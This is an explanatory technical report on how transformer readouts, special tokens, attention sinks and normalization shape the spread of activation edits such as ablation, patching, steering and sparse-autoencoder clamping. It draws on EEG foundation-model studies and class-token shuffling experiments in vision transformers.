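# How a transformer's readout, special tokens and normalization affect edits to its activations

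## Transformer readouts and internal edits: the background

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a sequence of vectors and updates those vectors layer by layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many systems that classify images or recordings of brain activity. Researchers often change some of the vectors, called activations, while the network is running, without changing its weights, and observe the effect on the output. Such a change is an *edit*, or internal intervention. Researchers use edits to learn what a part of the network contributes, or to reduce one unwanted behavior, such as insulting replies. Both uses work best when the edit changes one thing and leaves the rest of the model's behavior roughly as it was. Whether that happens depends partly on the architecture.

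### One image through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with very few changes. The largest Vision Transformer in the second paper splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The model turns each square into a *patch token* by multiplying its pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,280 numbers, then adding a learned vector that marks the square's position. It places one extra token in front, the *class token* ([CLS]), which starts out the same for every image. The resulting 257 vectors pass through 32 layers.

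Each token has a running vector that continues through all of those layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream* and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher inserts, for example at layer 10, and every later layer computes with it.

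A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of their length, is a score sᵢⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

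αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Sixteen heads do this in parallel in each layer of the largest Vision Transformer. The feed-forward network, two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, then processes each token separately. So inside the layers, an edit to one patch can affect another patch only through attention.

The model applies *LayerNorm*, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size, before attention and again before the feed-forward network. Both work on the rescaled copy, while the residual stream keeps its own size.

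The last step is the *readout*. The Vision Transformer normalizes the final class token once more and feeds it to a classifier that scores each category. The classifier doesn't receive the 256 patch vectors, so a patch can affect the answer only if attention has carried information from it into the class token. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words, and each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The readout converts the last token's final vector into probabilities for the next token.

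### Why attention has to go somewhere

Softmax weights always sum to one, because the denominator is the total of all the numerators. An attention head therefore cannot produce an output of zero just by scoring every token low. Suppose a head scores three tokens, none of them relevant, at −10 each. The three exponentials are tiny, but each is a third of the total, so each token gets a weight of 1/3. Scores of +10 would produce the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter.

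An attention head can also bring its output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very small value vector. If that token's score rises to 0 while the other two tokens' scores stay at −10, it receives 99.99% of the attention. An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention from many others, whatever its content.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of the text. That token has the smallest value vector of all, so the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

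Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need a sink to solve one artificial task of this kind, in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax attention model with an error close enough to zero must put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. A deeper model must do so in at least one layer, at one or more positions. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task without a sink. This contrast ties the sink in this task to the sum-to-one rule, but the theorem covers a narrow family of attention-only models, so it cannot explain every sink in a large language model.

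The rule also makes sinks awkward to edit. If a researcher removes a sink from the attention calculation, its weight passes to the remaining tokens, and heads that were adding almost nothing begin to add something. Setting the sink's key to zero instead makes its score 0, and since exp(0) is 1, the sink still takes a share of the attention, whose size depends on the other scores.

### Four design choices

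*Pooling* is a readout that combines many tokens into one vector, for example by averaging. The classifier of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, takes the class token joined end to end with the mean of all the patch tokens, according to *The Explainability Illusion* (2026). Editing the patch tokens can therefore affect the classifier's answer directly, even if the class token does not change. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) compared a class token, plain averaging and learned, attention-based pooling, and found them similarly accurate, though they did not test edits. They dropped the class token largely to save memory, since their chips padded 257 tokens up to the next multiple of 128.

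*Special tokens* stand for no particular part of the input. They include the class token and *register tokens*, which are extra learned tokens that give the model storage space and that the readout normally ignores. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has had registers from the start of its training, alongside its class and patch tokens. The rest of the network uses registers heavily. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) found that 29.1% of the class token's attention in the last layer of a small DINOv3 model goes to registers.

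*Attention sinks* usually form during training without anyone designing them, though the choice of softmax encourages them. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average. In the largest model (405 billion parameters), 78.29% of heads met that threshold, compared with 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, and describe sinks on separator tokens in the older language model BERT and on background patches in image models. Some sinks hold almost no information, while others store information about the whole input.

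Transformers differ in which *normalization* formula they use and where they apply it. The original transformer applied LayerNorm to the residual stream itself, after each part of a layer. The Vision Transformer applies it before each part. Su and colleagues report that most recent language models also normalize before each part, using a simpler variant called RMSNorm. In all these versions, the scaling depends on the token's whole vector, so an edit that makes one dimension very large shrinks every other dimension in the normalized output.

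### The kinds of edit

The crudest edit is *zero-ablation*, which replaces an activation with zeros. Researchers use it to test whether a model needs a component, such as an attention head or a token. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to think it represents a neutral state. For example, if a head produces nearly the same vector for every input, later layers have adapted to that constant during training. Zero-ablation removes both the constant and whatever information the head carried about the particular input.

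*Mean-substitution* replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Mean-substitution removes information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant, a distinction that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) draws. It is the better test of whether the model depends on what a component conveys about a specific input.

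A third option, *activation patching*, is to swap in activations from another input. A researcher runs the model on one input, saves some activations, and writes them over the corresponding activations during a run on a second input. Suppose the first input is a question about the capital of France and the second is about the capital of Italy. If the swap changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the edited location carries information about the country. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Resample ablation usually refers to a swap meant to remove information, often with a randomly chosen input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also use "activation patching" for ablations.

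The choice among these replacements can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test that kept only the components its method had linked to a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it came from another input. The paper attributes this to most of the network's output at any position working against the token it ends up predicting, so that zeroing the rest of the network removes the opposition. In the reverse test, which removed the identified components, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven percentage points.

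The remaining edits aim at control more than diagnosis. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to encourage or discourage a behavior. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed one from just two prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations h₊ and h₋ at the same layer, and added the scaled difference to the residual stream during a new run:

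h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The number c sets the strength. A similar vector for weddings, inserted at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

*Clamping* holds one feature at a chosen value. It usually relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent an activation using a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher overwrites the feature's value, converts the result back into an ordinary activation and runs the rest of the model. Setting the feature to zero tests whether it is necessary for a behavior. Setting it to a high value tests whether it is enough to produce the behavior, and can also be used to steer the model.

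### Where off-target effects come from

A *targeted edit* changes the behavior its designer intended to change and leaves other behaviors mostly unchanged. An *off-target effect* is a change in something the edit was supposed to leave alone. Selectivity compares the intended change with the off-target effects, so any score for it depends on which other behaviors the researcher measures.

Steering shows how much that decision matters. Turner and colleagues reported that their method preserved performance on unrelated tasks. Yet when they used it to make the language model OPT less toxic, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 while a measure of *disfluency* rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Later studies found larger side effects. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported that steering Gemma-2-9B-IT by the same method with a success rate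 of 30–40% lowered performance on other tasks by 10–20%. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) cross-checked 67 behaviors in three language models and found that side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering behavior A can affect behavior B differently from how steering B affects A.

At least three different things can produce such effects, and they call for different remedies.

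**Shared directions.** Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it holds more features than that, some must overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second. Nguyen and colleagues measure this "collateral damage" as the average of (f · (x − h))² over all the feature directions f that the edit did not target, where h is the original activation and x is the edited one.

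In the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this quantity's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. The correlation alone is weak evidence that overlap lowers accuracy, since a bigger edit could raise collateral damage and also hurt accuracy for some other reason. A comparison of two steering methods provides stronger evidence. Both rotate the activation toward the target and keep its length fixed, but the method from Nguyen and colleagues chooses a rotation that disturbs heavily used directions as little as possible. It steered more successfully than the plain rotation while preserving performance.

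**Unfamiliar activations.** An edit can also create an activation unlike any the model produces by itself, even when it only combines parts of natural activations. Suppose a model's activations for some category fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the center. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, with a proof that extends it to most other shapes. They also measured three common editing methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published edits are much more drastic, multiplying feature values by as much as 15.

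An unfamiliar activation is not always harmful. If the next weight matrix W maps the added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Other edits can activate pathways that normal inputs never use. Grant and colleagues demonstrated harmful edits of this kind in small synthetic examples, which don't show how often such edits occur in large models.

**Architecture.** An edit can spread even if its direction overlaps with no other feature and the new activation looks ordinary. Attention copies part of the change into other tokens, and if the edit alters a key, softmax redistributes weight among unedited tokens. Normalization rescales the unedited dimensions of the edited token, and a pooled readout mixes that token into the summary of the whole input. This third cause is the subject of this report.

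Barbero and colleagues offer a first indication that the beginning-of-sequence token affects how far an edit spreads. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the difference through the other tokens' activations. It spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence token, which fits the idea that a sink limits mixing between tokens. But they changed an input word, not an activation, and removing the token may itself put the model in an unfamiliar state, which could account for some of the extra spread. In small models that they trained with that token always in first position, removing it raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56.

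The question for each case is then whether a different readout, token layout or normalization would have confined the change caused by the same edit. The best test would be to train two models that differ in only one of these respects and give both the same edit. Few researchers have done this. More often they compare existing models that differ in several ways at once, or try several edits on a single model. Trying several edits can at least rule out a wrong explanation. If replacing a token with zeros ruins the output but replacing it with its average does not, the zeros caused the damage, and the model did not need the token's information about the particular input.

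## Measuring off-target effects: clinical concepts in three EEG models

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy and other disorders. A model trained to sort these recordings into normal and abnormal may also pick up the patient's age, sex or medication. Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they could remove one such concept from a model's activations while leaving another in place. They scored each attempt by its *excess selectivity*, which measures how much more an edit damages its target than something it should have spared.

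Their recordings came from 3,036 children and adults and lasted 34 minutes on average. About 30% were abnormal, and most of those showed the sharp discharges associated with epilepsy. The researchers cut the recordings into one-minute windows and fine-tuned three existing transformers, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, to tell normal from abnormal.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. In the second layer of SleepFM, for example, each token is a vector of 128 numbers, which the autoencoder represents using exactly 64 features from a dictionary of 1,024.

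### The edit, step by step

The concepts were abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. Suppose the goal is to make abnormal recordings look normal to the model.

1. *Rank the features.* A simple linear classifier, trained on the layer's activations, finds the direction v that best separates abnormal from normal recordings. Each feature i in the dictionary has a direction wᵢ of its own, which it adds to the activation when active. The researchers rank the features by |v · wᵢ|, so the features that point most nearly along v, or directly against it, come first.
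2. *Clamp the top fraction.* They compute the average value of every feature over the normal recordings. Then they take a fraction f of the dictionary, starting from the top of the ranking, and overwrite those features with the averages.
3. *Decode.* The autoencoder converts the altered feature values back into an ordinary activation vector.
4. *Score with frozen probes.* A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. One probe predicts the target, abnormality, and another predicts an off-target concept, in this case age. For every target other than abnormality, the off-target concept was abnormality. The researchers trained both probes once, on decoded activations with nothing clamped, and kept them fixed from then on.

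They repeated this for values of f from 0 to 1. At f = 1 every clamped recording has identical feature values, so no probe can distinguish them. Because every sweep ends this way, the important result is which concept disappears first.

### Excess selectivity

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the probes' accuracy. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two abnormal recordings scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal recordings 0.6 and 0.1. The abnormal recording scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three fine-tuned models reached AUROCs between 0.939 and 0.954 on the normal/abnormal task.

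Plotting each probe's AUROC against f gives two curves. The selectivity of an edit is the area between them:

Δ = ∫₀¹ [AUROC_off-target(f) − AUROC_target(f)] df

A large area means that the target faded early while the off-target concept survived. But one probe may simply be more fragile than the other, and clamping features at random would then produce an area too. So Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also clamp the features in random order, average the resulting areas, and subtract:

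excess selectivity = Δ(ranked order) − average Δ(random order)

The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| AUROC at fraction clamped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective edit: target | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selective edit: off-target | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Random clamping: target | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
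| Random clamping: off-target | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Unselective edit: target | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unselective edit: off-target | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the selective edit, the gaps between the curves are −0.05, 0.23, 0.24, 0.14 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.146. Random clamping gives about −0.019, which is negative because the target probe started out more accurate. The excess selectivity is 0.146 − (−0.019) = 0.165.

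The unselective edit removes the target almost as quickly, but it also removes the off-target concept. Its gaps are the same as those under random clamping, so its excess selectivity is 0. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call this a "wrecking-ball" intervention.

A score near zero is ambiguous by itself, though. It can come from an edit that heavily disrupts both probes, or from one that, like random clamping, barely affects either until late in the sweep. The curves are needed to distinguish the two cases.

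### Which concepts could be edited

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues sort their results into three groups, using the target probe's AUROC before any clamping together with the excess selectivity.

Some concepts were *encoded and steerable*, meaning that the probe could decode them well and the edit removed them selectively. This group includes abnormality and age in layers 2 and 3 of SleepFM, and anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM.

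Others were *encoded but not steerable*. In REVE, abnormality was easy to read at every representative layer, but the ranked edit was about as unselective as random clamping. The two wrecking-ball examples, psychiatric medication in layer 1 of SleepFM and age in layer 4 of LaBraM, also belong to this group. In both, the abnormality probe failed along with the target probe.

Sex was weakly encoded in all three models, with an AUROC below 0.7 before any edit. An edit can't lower a probe's performance much when it is already close to chance, so a low selectivity score for sex is uninformative.

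The usual explanation for a wrecking ball is that the two concepts share directions. Age and abnormality are likely to share them, because slow brain waves that are normal in a young child can be a sign of disease in an adult. But the two concepts could be separated in SleepFM. All three models were fine-tuned on the same cohort, so a correlation between age and illness among these patients can't fully explain why REVE's abnormality features were hard to edit selectively.

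The researchers also translated one successful edit, in layer 2 of SleepFM, into a frequency spectrum that a neurologist could read. They trained a separate small network to recover the strength of each EEG frequency from a token's activation, then used it to decode an abnormal adult recording before and after the edit. The recording had too much slow activity and a weak alpha rhythm (roughly 8–12 cycles per second). Clamping 164 of the 1,024 features brought the whole decoded spectrum within the range of the normal group. Some of this change is expected because clamping replaces feature values with the normal group's averages, but the result shows that clamping 16% of the features was enough.

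### How far to trust the score

Excess selectivity depends on the probes, and a probe for one concept can rely on another. If most of the older patients in a dataset are ill, a classifier trained to predict age can do fairly well by detecting illness. An edit that removes abnormality will then lower the age probe's accuracy even if the model's representation of age is unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training its measuring probes on a subset of examples in which the target and off-target labels were independent. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues don't report balancing their labels in this way, so some of the apparent entanglement could come from the probes.

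A frozen probe can also fail when the information is still there. Clamping may move the information to a direction the probe doesn't use, or create an activation unlike those the probe was trained on. The second is a concern here because the autoencoder normally leaves most features at zero, while a feature's average over many recordings is rarely exactly zero. Clamping features to their averages can therefore turn on many normally inactive features at once. Training a new probe on the edited activations would show whether the concept was still recoverable.

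Random clamping is a useful control, but it matches only the number of features clamped, not the size of the resulting change. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) showed how much that size can matter in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*. They removed the alpha band from EEG recordings and measured how much the autoencoder features of three models, including REVE, responded. The response was on average 7.33 times as large as when they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 cycles per second. But alpha waves are much stronger, so removing them also changed the recordings far more. When they weakened the larger edit until both edits distorted the recording equally, the ratio fell to 1.42.

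Cao and colleagues edited the input rather than the activations, so their figures can't be used to correct the clamping results. Still, features that line up with a concept may move the activation further than random ones. A stricter control would clamp random features until they moved the activation as far as the concept features do.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the architecture

We can't tell whether REVE's architecture makes it harder to edit than SleepFM, because the models differ in too many ways at once. The table gives the versions that Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues fine-tuned.

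| | SleepFM | REVE | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token (width) | 128 | 512 | 200 |
| Layers (depth) | 3 | 22 | 12 |
| Pretraining task | match different signals from the same sleeper | reconstruct hidden stretches of EEG | predict the spectrum of hidden stretches |
| Hours of pretraining data | about 585,000 | about 60,000 | about 2,500 |
| Tokens per one-minute window | 60 | 1,254 | 1,140 |
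| Readout | pooling over time, then a linear classifier | mean of all tokens, then a linear classifier | mean of all tokens, then a linear classifier |

A token covers one second of EEG in all three models, but it combines all the electrodes in SleepFM and covers only one in REVE and LaBraM.

The models also differ internally, and any of these differences could affect how concepts overlap. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm and added a second pretraining task, in which the model must reconstruct the hidden signal from a single vector pooled from all its layers. This task is meant to spread useful information through the whole network. SleepFM begins with six convolutional layers and uses attention to combine the electrodes, according to *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*.

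The edits also differ in size. Each dictionary has eight features per model dimension, which gives SleepFM 1,024 features and REVE 4,096. Clamping the top 10% therefore changes about 102 features in SleepFM and 409 in REVE, although each token has 64 active features in both models.

The readout is a particularly weak explanation for the differences in selectivity. REVE and LaBraM use the same kind of readout, so a difference between them must have another source. Selectivity also varied within SleepFM, where the readout is constant. An edit in layer 1 was nonselective, while edits in layers 2 and 3 were selective, though the concepts differed.

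More fundamentally, the probes scored the decoded activation at the layer where the clamping took place. The altered activation never passed through the later layers or the readout to produce a new diagnosis. So the low scores are evidence of entangled representations at the edited layer, subject to the doubts about the probes, but they can't show that pooling, attention or normalization spread the edit. The readout could have shaped those representations indirectly, because fine-tuning adjusted all the layers to suit it, but testing that would require fine-tuning the same model with different readouts.

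The gap is smaller for an edit at a model's last layer, such as the one to LaBraM's anti-seizure medication features, because only the readout remains between the edit and the model's answer. But the probes are still separate classifiers, so their scores may not match the output of the model's own classifier.

One partial remedy is to compare each model with an untrained copy of itself. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, did this for accuracy, though not for edits. When the task was to recognize which movement a person was imagining, REVE's Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.18 higher than that of another model, EEG-DINO. Pretraining had raised each model's score by only about 0.05. Most of the gap already existed when both networks had random weights, so that part could not have come from pretraining. The same comparison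 for excess selectivity would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of the network's design.

### Measuring at the model's own output

A researcher could adapt excess selectivity to test the architecture by putting the decoded activation back into the layer it came from instead of giving it to a probe. They would then run the remaining layers and the readout, and calculate the same areas from the final outputs.

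Much of what is needed to measure off-target effects already exists. To check their autoencoders, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without clamping anything, and ran the rest of the network. The AUROC for abnormality fell by no more than 0.017 at any layer of any of the three models. Reconstruction alone does little damage, so a large drop in AUROC after clamping would be mostly due to the clamping.

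The main obstacle is that each fine-tuned model outputs only an abnormality score, while measuring an off-target effect on age requires an output for age. A researcher could add one by training a linear classifier on the model's final pooled vector before making any edits, then freezing it. Fine-tuning the model on several concepts from the start would be a more natural test, but it would also change the representations.

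*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows that sending edits through the full network is practical. It covers three models, LaBraM, CSBrain and CBraMod, on five clinical tasks. Each edit removed the directions associated with one of 63 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in a frequency band, at the layer where a probe could read that measurement best. The rest of the network then ran unchanged. Probes could read the measurement in 847 of the 945 combinations of model, task and measurement. In 648 of those 847, removing its directions reliably lowered the model's performance, and by more than removing a random set of directions did.

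In the other 199, almost a quarter of those the probes could read, the test found no reliable effect on the model's answer. Probes at the edited layer would have given a misleading impression of what the model used. This experiment still doesn't measure selectivity, because it tracked only one task at a time.

Canby and colleagues compared probe scores with a model's behavior more directly. They edited the language model BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then let BERT's own output layer choose the verb. Edits that scored well on the probes, meaning they changed the target property thoroughly and spared an off-target one, generally had more effect on the choice of verb. But for one family of methods, the effect was largest at settings too strong to get the best probe scores, where the edits also did more off-target damage.

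Measuring excess selectivity at both the edited layer and the output would help locate the cause of an off-target effect. Suppose an edit scores 0.16 at the edited layer and 0.04 at the output (both numbers are invented). Then the concepts were separable at the edited layer, and something later in the network mixed the edit's effects. If the score is already 0.02 at the edited layer, the problem starts in the representation or the choice of features, and changing the readout is unlikely to fix it.

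A researcher could test whether the readout caused a drop by changing only the readout and keeping the rest of the model fixed. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues made this kind of change with pretrained, frozen EEG models, replacing learned, attention-based pooling with a plain average while keeping the same type of classifier and training procedure. Learned pooling raised Cohen's kappa by 0.031 for imagined movement and 0.051 for detecting responses to flickering lights, but by only 0.006 for sleep staging and 0.007 for clinical diagnosis.

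Clinical diagnosis would be a good task for the experiment because the two readouts are almost equally accurate before any edit. If the same edit were more selective with one readout than with the other, a difference in starting accuracy would be unlikely to explain it. With averaging, the effect of changing a few tokens follows from simple arithmetic, but with learned pooling, the edit can also change how much weight each token gets.

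AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an edit that raised every patient's abnormality score by the same amount would leave it unchanged. But a clinic that flags every score above a fixed threshold could then start flagging many healthy people. To detect this off-target effect, a study would also need to count how many diagnoses change at that threshold.

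## Class token or average: how pooling passes on an edit

How much of an edit reaches the model's answer depends on the readout. Each readout's formula gives the exact amount for edits to the final token vectors, but not for edits in earlier layers, because attention copies part of the change into other tokens before the readout.

### Edits to the final token vectors

Take an image model with N = 256 patch tokens. A researcher adds a vector d of length 8 to one of them, after the last layer and the final normalization. With average pooling, the classifier receives

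z = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

so z moves by d/N, a distance of 8/256, or about 0.031. Adding d to k patches moves z by kd/N, and adding it to all 256 moves z by the full 8.

A linear classifier preserves these proportions. Its score for a class with weight vector w is w · z, which equals the average of w · hᵢ over the N patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes how to turn these patch scores into a heat map of the evidence for a class. Adding d to one patch changes the class score by w · d/N, so a researcher can calculate the effect of an edit in advance.

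With a class-token readout, z is the final class token. An edit of size 8 to that token moves z by 8, but even editing all 256 final patch tokens doesn't change z.

Attention pooling is harder to predict. It works like an attention head with a single learned query, so the classifier receives the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. An edit can change both a token's value and its weight. Suppose four tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.25. If an edit raises one score by 2, that token's weight becomes

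e² / (e² + 3) = 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71

and the other three weights fall to about 0.10. The classifier now receives less than 40% of what it used to receive from three tokens that nobody edited.

Among 256 tokens, the same increase would raise the edited token's weight only from 0.004 to 0.028. But an increase of 8 would raise it to 0.92, so the weight is not limited to 1/N.

Adding the same d to every token doesn't change the attention weights if the query is fixed and no normalization comes between the edit and the scores, because all the scores change by the same amount and softmax depends only on their differences. The table shows how far an edit of length 8 moves the vector that the classifier receives. The last row assumes that the value matrix preserves lengths.

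| Readout | Edit to one patch | Same edit to every patch | Edit to the class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Average of the patches | 0.031 | 8 | 0 |
| Class token joined to the average | 0.031 | 8 | 8 |
| Attention pooling over the patches | depends on the weights | 8 | 0 |

### Edits in earlier layers

Now suppose the researcher edits the patch just before an attention layer, and each of the other 255 patches gives it 5% of its attention. If the value vectors copy the change faithfully, each of those patches moves by 0.05d. The average then moves by

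(1 + 255 × 0.05) d/256 = 13.75 d/256

which is 0.43 for an edit of length 8, almost 14 times the final-layer figure. If the edited patch received only an even share of attention, 1/256, the factor would be about 2. An edit to a popular token therefore spreads much further than an edit to an ordinary one, unless the popular token is a sink with a value vector that stays close to zero.

With a class-token readout, an edit made to a patch one layer earlier also affects the readout, because it enters the class token in proportion to the attention that the class token gives that patch.

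Changes can also spread from the class token to the patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) studied the large version of DINOv2 on 100 photographs. They looked at "rogue" patches, background patches that end up receiving more of the class token's attention than any object patch does. At layer 15, these patches gave the class token 0.40 of their attention on average, so an edit to the class token at that depth could easily reach them.

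Blocking this route at every layer reduced the average length of the rogue patch vectors by 76%, from 523 to 124. The average for patches showing the object fell much less, from 56.7 to 51.3. The route therefore has large effects on some patches, but the experiment doesn't measure how selective an edit to the class token would be.

### Shuffling class tokens between images

If later layers keep copying information from the patches into the class token, an early edit to that token may have little effect on the answer. *Lab Note*, a January 2026 blog post, tests this on five image transformers (ViT, BEiT, DeiT, DINOv2 and CLIP). It runs ImageNet photographs through each model in batches of 128 and, at one chosen layer, shuffles the class tokens within the batch. Each image then continues with its own patches and, almost always, another image's class token. Shuffling is gentler than zeroing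 the class token, which other researchers have tried in DINO models, because every replacement is a vector the model produced.

Shuffling in the early and middle layers had almost no effect on accuracy, while shuffling in the last layers reduced it. Yet linear probes could predict the image's label from the class token well before the answer depended on that token, and their accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer.

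The test shows that the model can do without the early class token's information about the image. The post's conclusion that the network never uses this information is a little too strong. If the patches contain the same information, later layers can restore it after the shuffle, even if the model normally draws on both the class token and the patches.

The readouts explain most of the differences between the models. DeiT averages the outputs of its class token and a second special token trained to imitate another network. DINOv2's classifier receives the average of the patches in addition to the class token. With these additional sources switched off, shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, as expected from the table above, while accuracy was higher with them on.

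Shuffling had little effect on CLIP at any layer the author tested. In this test, CLIP's classifier received only the average of the patch tokens, which a shuffle after the last layer could not change. Earlier shuffles could have changed the patch tokens through attention, but evidently did little damage that way.

This result reflects the readout used in the test more than CLIP itself. The linear classifier that the author added to the frozen model had poor accuracy. A probe on CLIP's final class token did better, and a classifier that used that token would presumably have failed under a last-layer shuffle, as the others did.

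Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, made more precise swaps in a 12-layer Vision Transformer that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They ran it on pairs of images, for example one with two objects and one with only the first of them, and copied individual tokens from one run to the other:

- Copying the second object's token into the one-object run changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers.
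- Copying the token of the object that appeared in both images also changed the count, in the middle layers. By then the token had picked up something about the rest of the image.
- Copying the class token changed the count only in the final layers, although probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers.

In the final layers, probes could also read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches no longer had any effect. A probe-based score like the one in the EEG study would have rated the final-layer patches as a good place to edit the count, even though the readout doesn't use them.

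A similar pattern appears in models that give written answers to questions about images, where the readout uses the last token. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing only the last token's activation at a chosen layer left 90–98% of answers unchanged. Replacing the whole sequence had a much larger effect, nearly all of which came from the image tokens. So when the readout uses a single token, editing that token alone works only near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the answer depends mostly on the tokens that feed into it.

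### What averaging protects and what it costs

Averaging dampens local errors. If one of 256 patches is wrong by 8, the pooled vector moves by 0.031. If all 256 patches are wrong by 8 in independent random directions, most of the errors cancel, and the pooled vector typically moves by 8/√256, or 0.5. If the errors are all in the same direction, none of them cancel, and the pooled vector moves by 8.

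Averaging also requires a deliberate edit to be larger. To move the average of 256 patches by 1, a researcher can move one patch by 256, which would probably put it far outside its normal range, or move every patch by 1. Moving every patch by 1 is the smallest possible edit, with a combined length of √256 = 16. With a class-token readout, moving the class token by 1 is enough.

An edit to every patch can disturb tasks that use the patches individually. Segmentation, for instance, labels each region of an image from that region's patch tokens. If a classifier and a segmentation program use the same model's tokens, an edit meant to make the classifier less likely to choose "dog" also shifts the patches showing grass and sky.

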